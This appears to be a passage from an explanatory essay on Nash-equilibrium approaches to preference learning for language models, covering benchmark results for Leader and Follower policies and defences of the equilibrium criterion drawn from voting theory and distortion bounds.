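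A larger experiment shows why it is worth scoring both responses on more than preferences. Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions. The Follower had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval than the Leader (44.6% vs. 35.0%). But its IFEval accuracy was 61.9%, lower than both the Leader's 71.7% and the model's 67.5% before training. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be responsible, because the model's accuracy also dropped when it acted as the Follower before training.

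### Replies in defence of the equilibrium criterion

A supporter of the equilibrium criterion can reply that mixing satisfies fewer people. If a system can't tell its users apart, always giving the short answer gives 51% of people the answer they prefer. The matching policy does so only 50.02% of the time, because it often gives people on both sides the answer they like less. With a 70–30 split, the figures are 70% and 58%. Matching may still be fairer, because it gives everyone a chance of getting the answer they prefer.

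The remedies for minorities also keep much of the equilibrium approach. GLHF applies the criterion within each group, and Cai and Zheng's policy is an equilibrium of a game with more players. One can therefore accept the objections about minorities and still conclude that the evaluator should keep equilibrium and change the game.

A second defence comes from voting theory. The Nash policy is a maximal lottery, so it is Condorcet and Smith consistent. Shi and colleagues credit Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) with proving that Nash learning is Condorcet consistent when it includes a suitable rule for ties. RLHF lacks this guarantee when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, as the earlier three-player example showed.

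The distortion results also support the Nash policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method has a lower worst-case distortion than Nash learning. The lost utility is therefore due to the limited data rather than the equilibrium criterion. If each user makes several comparisons, a method that tracks who made them might do better.

That defence concerns the worst case, but an evaluator usually has a particular policy and population to assess. In the example where 16% of users benefit greatly from the long answer, single votes show only that the short answer wins 50.6% of the time. Asking the same people to choose repeatedly, or to rate both answers, could reveal that the long answer does more good.
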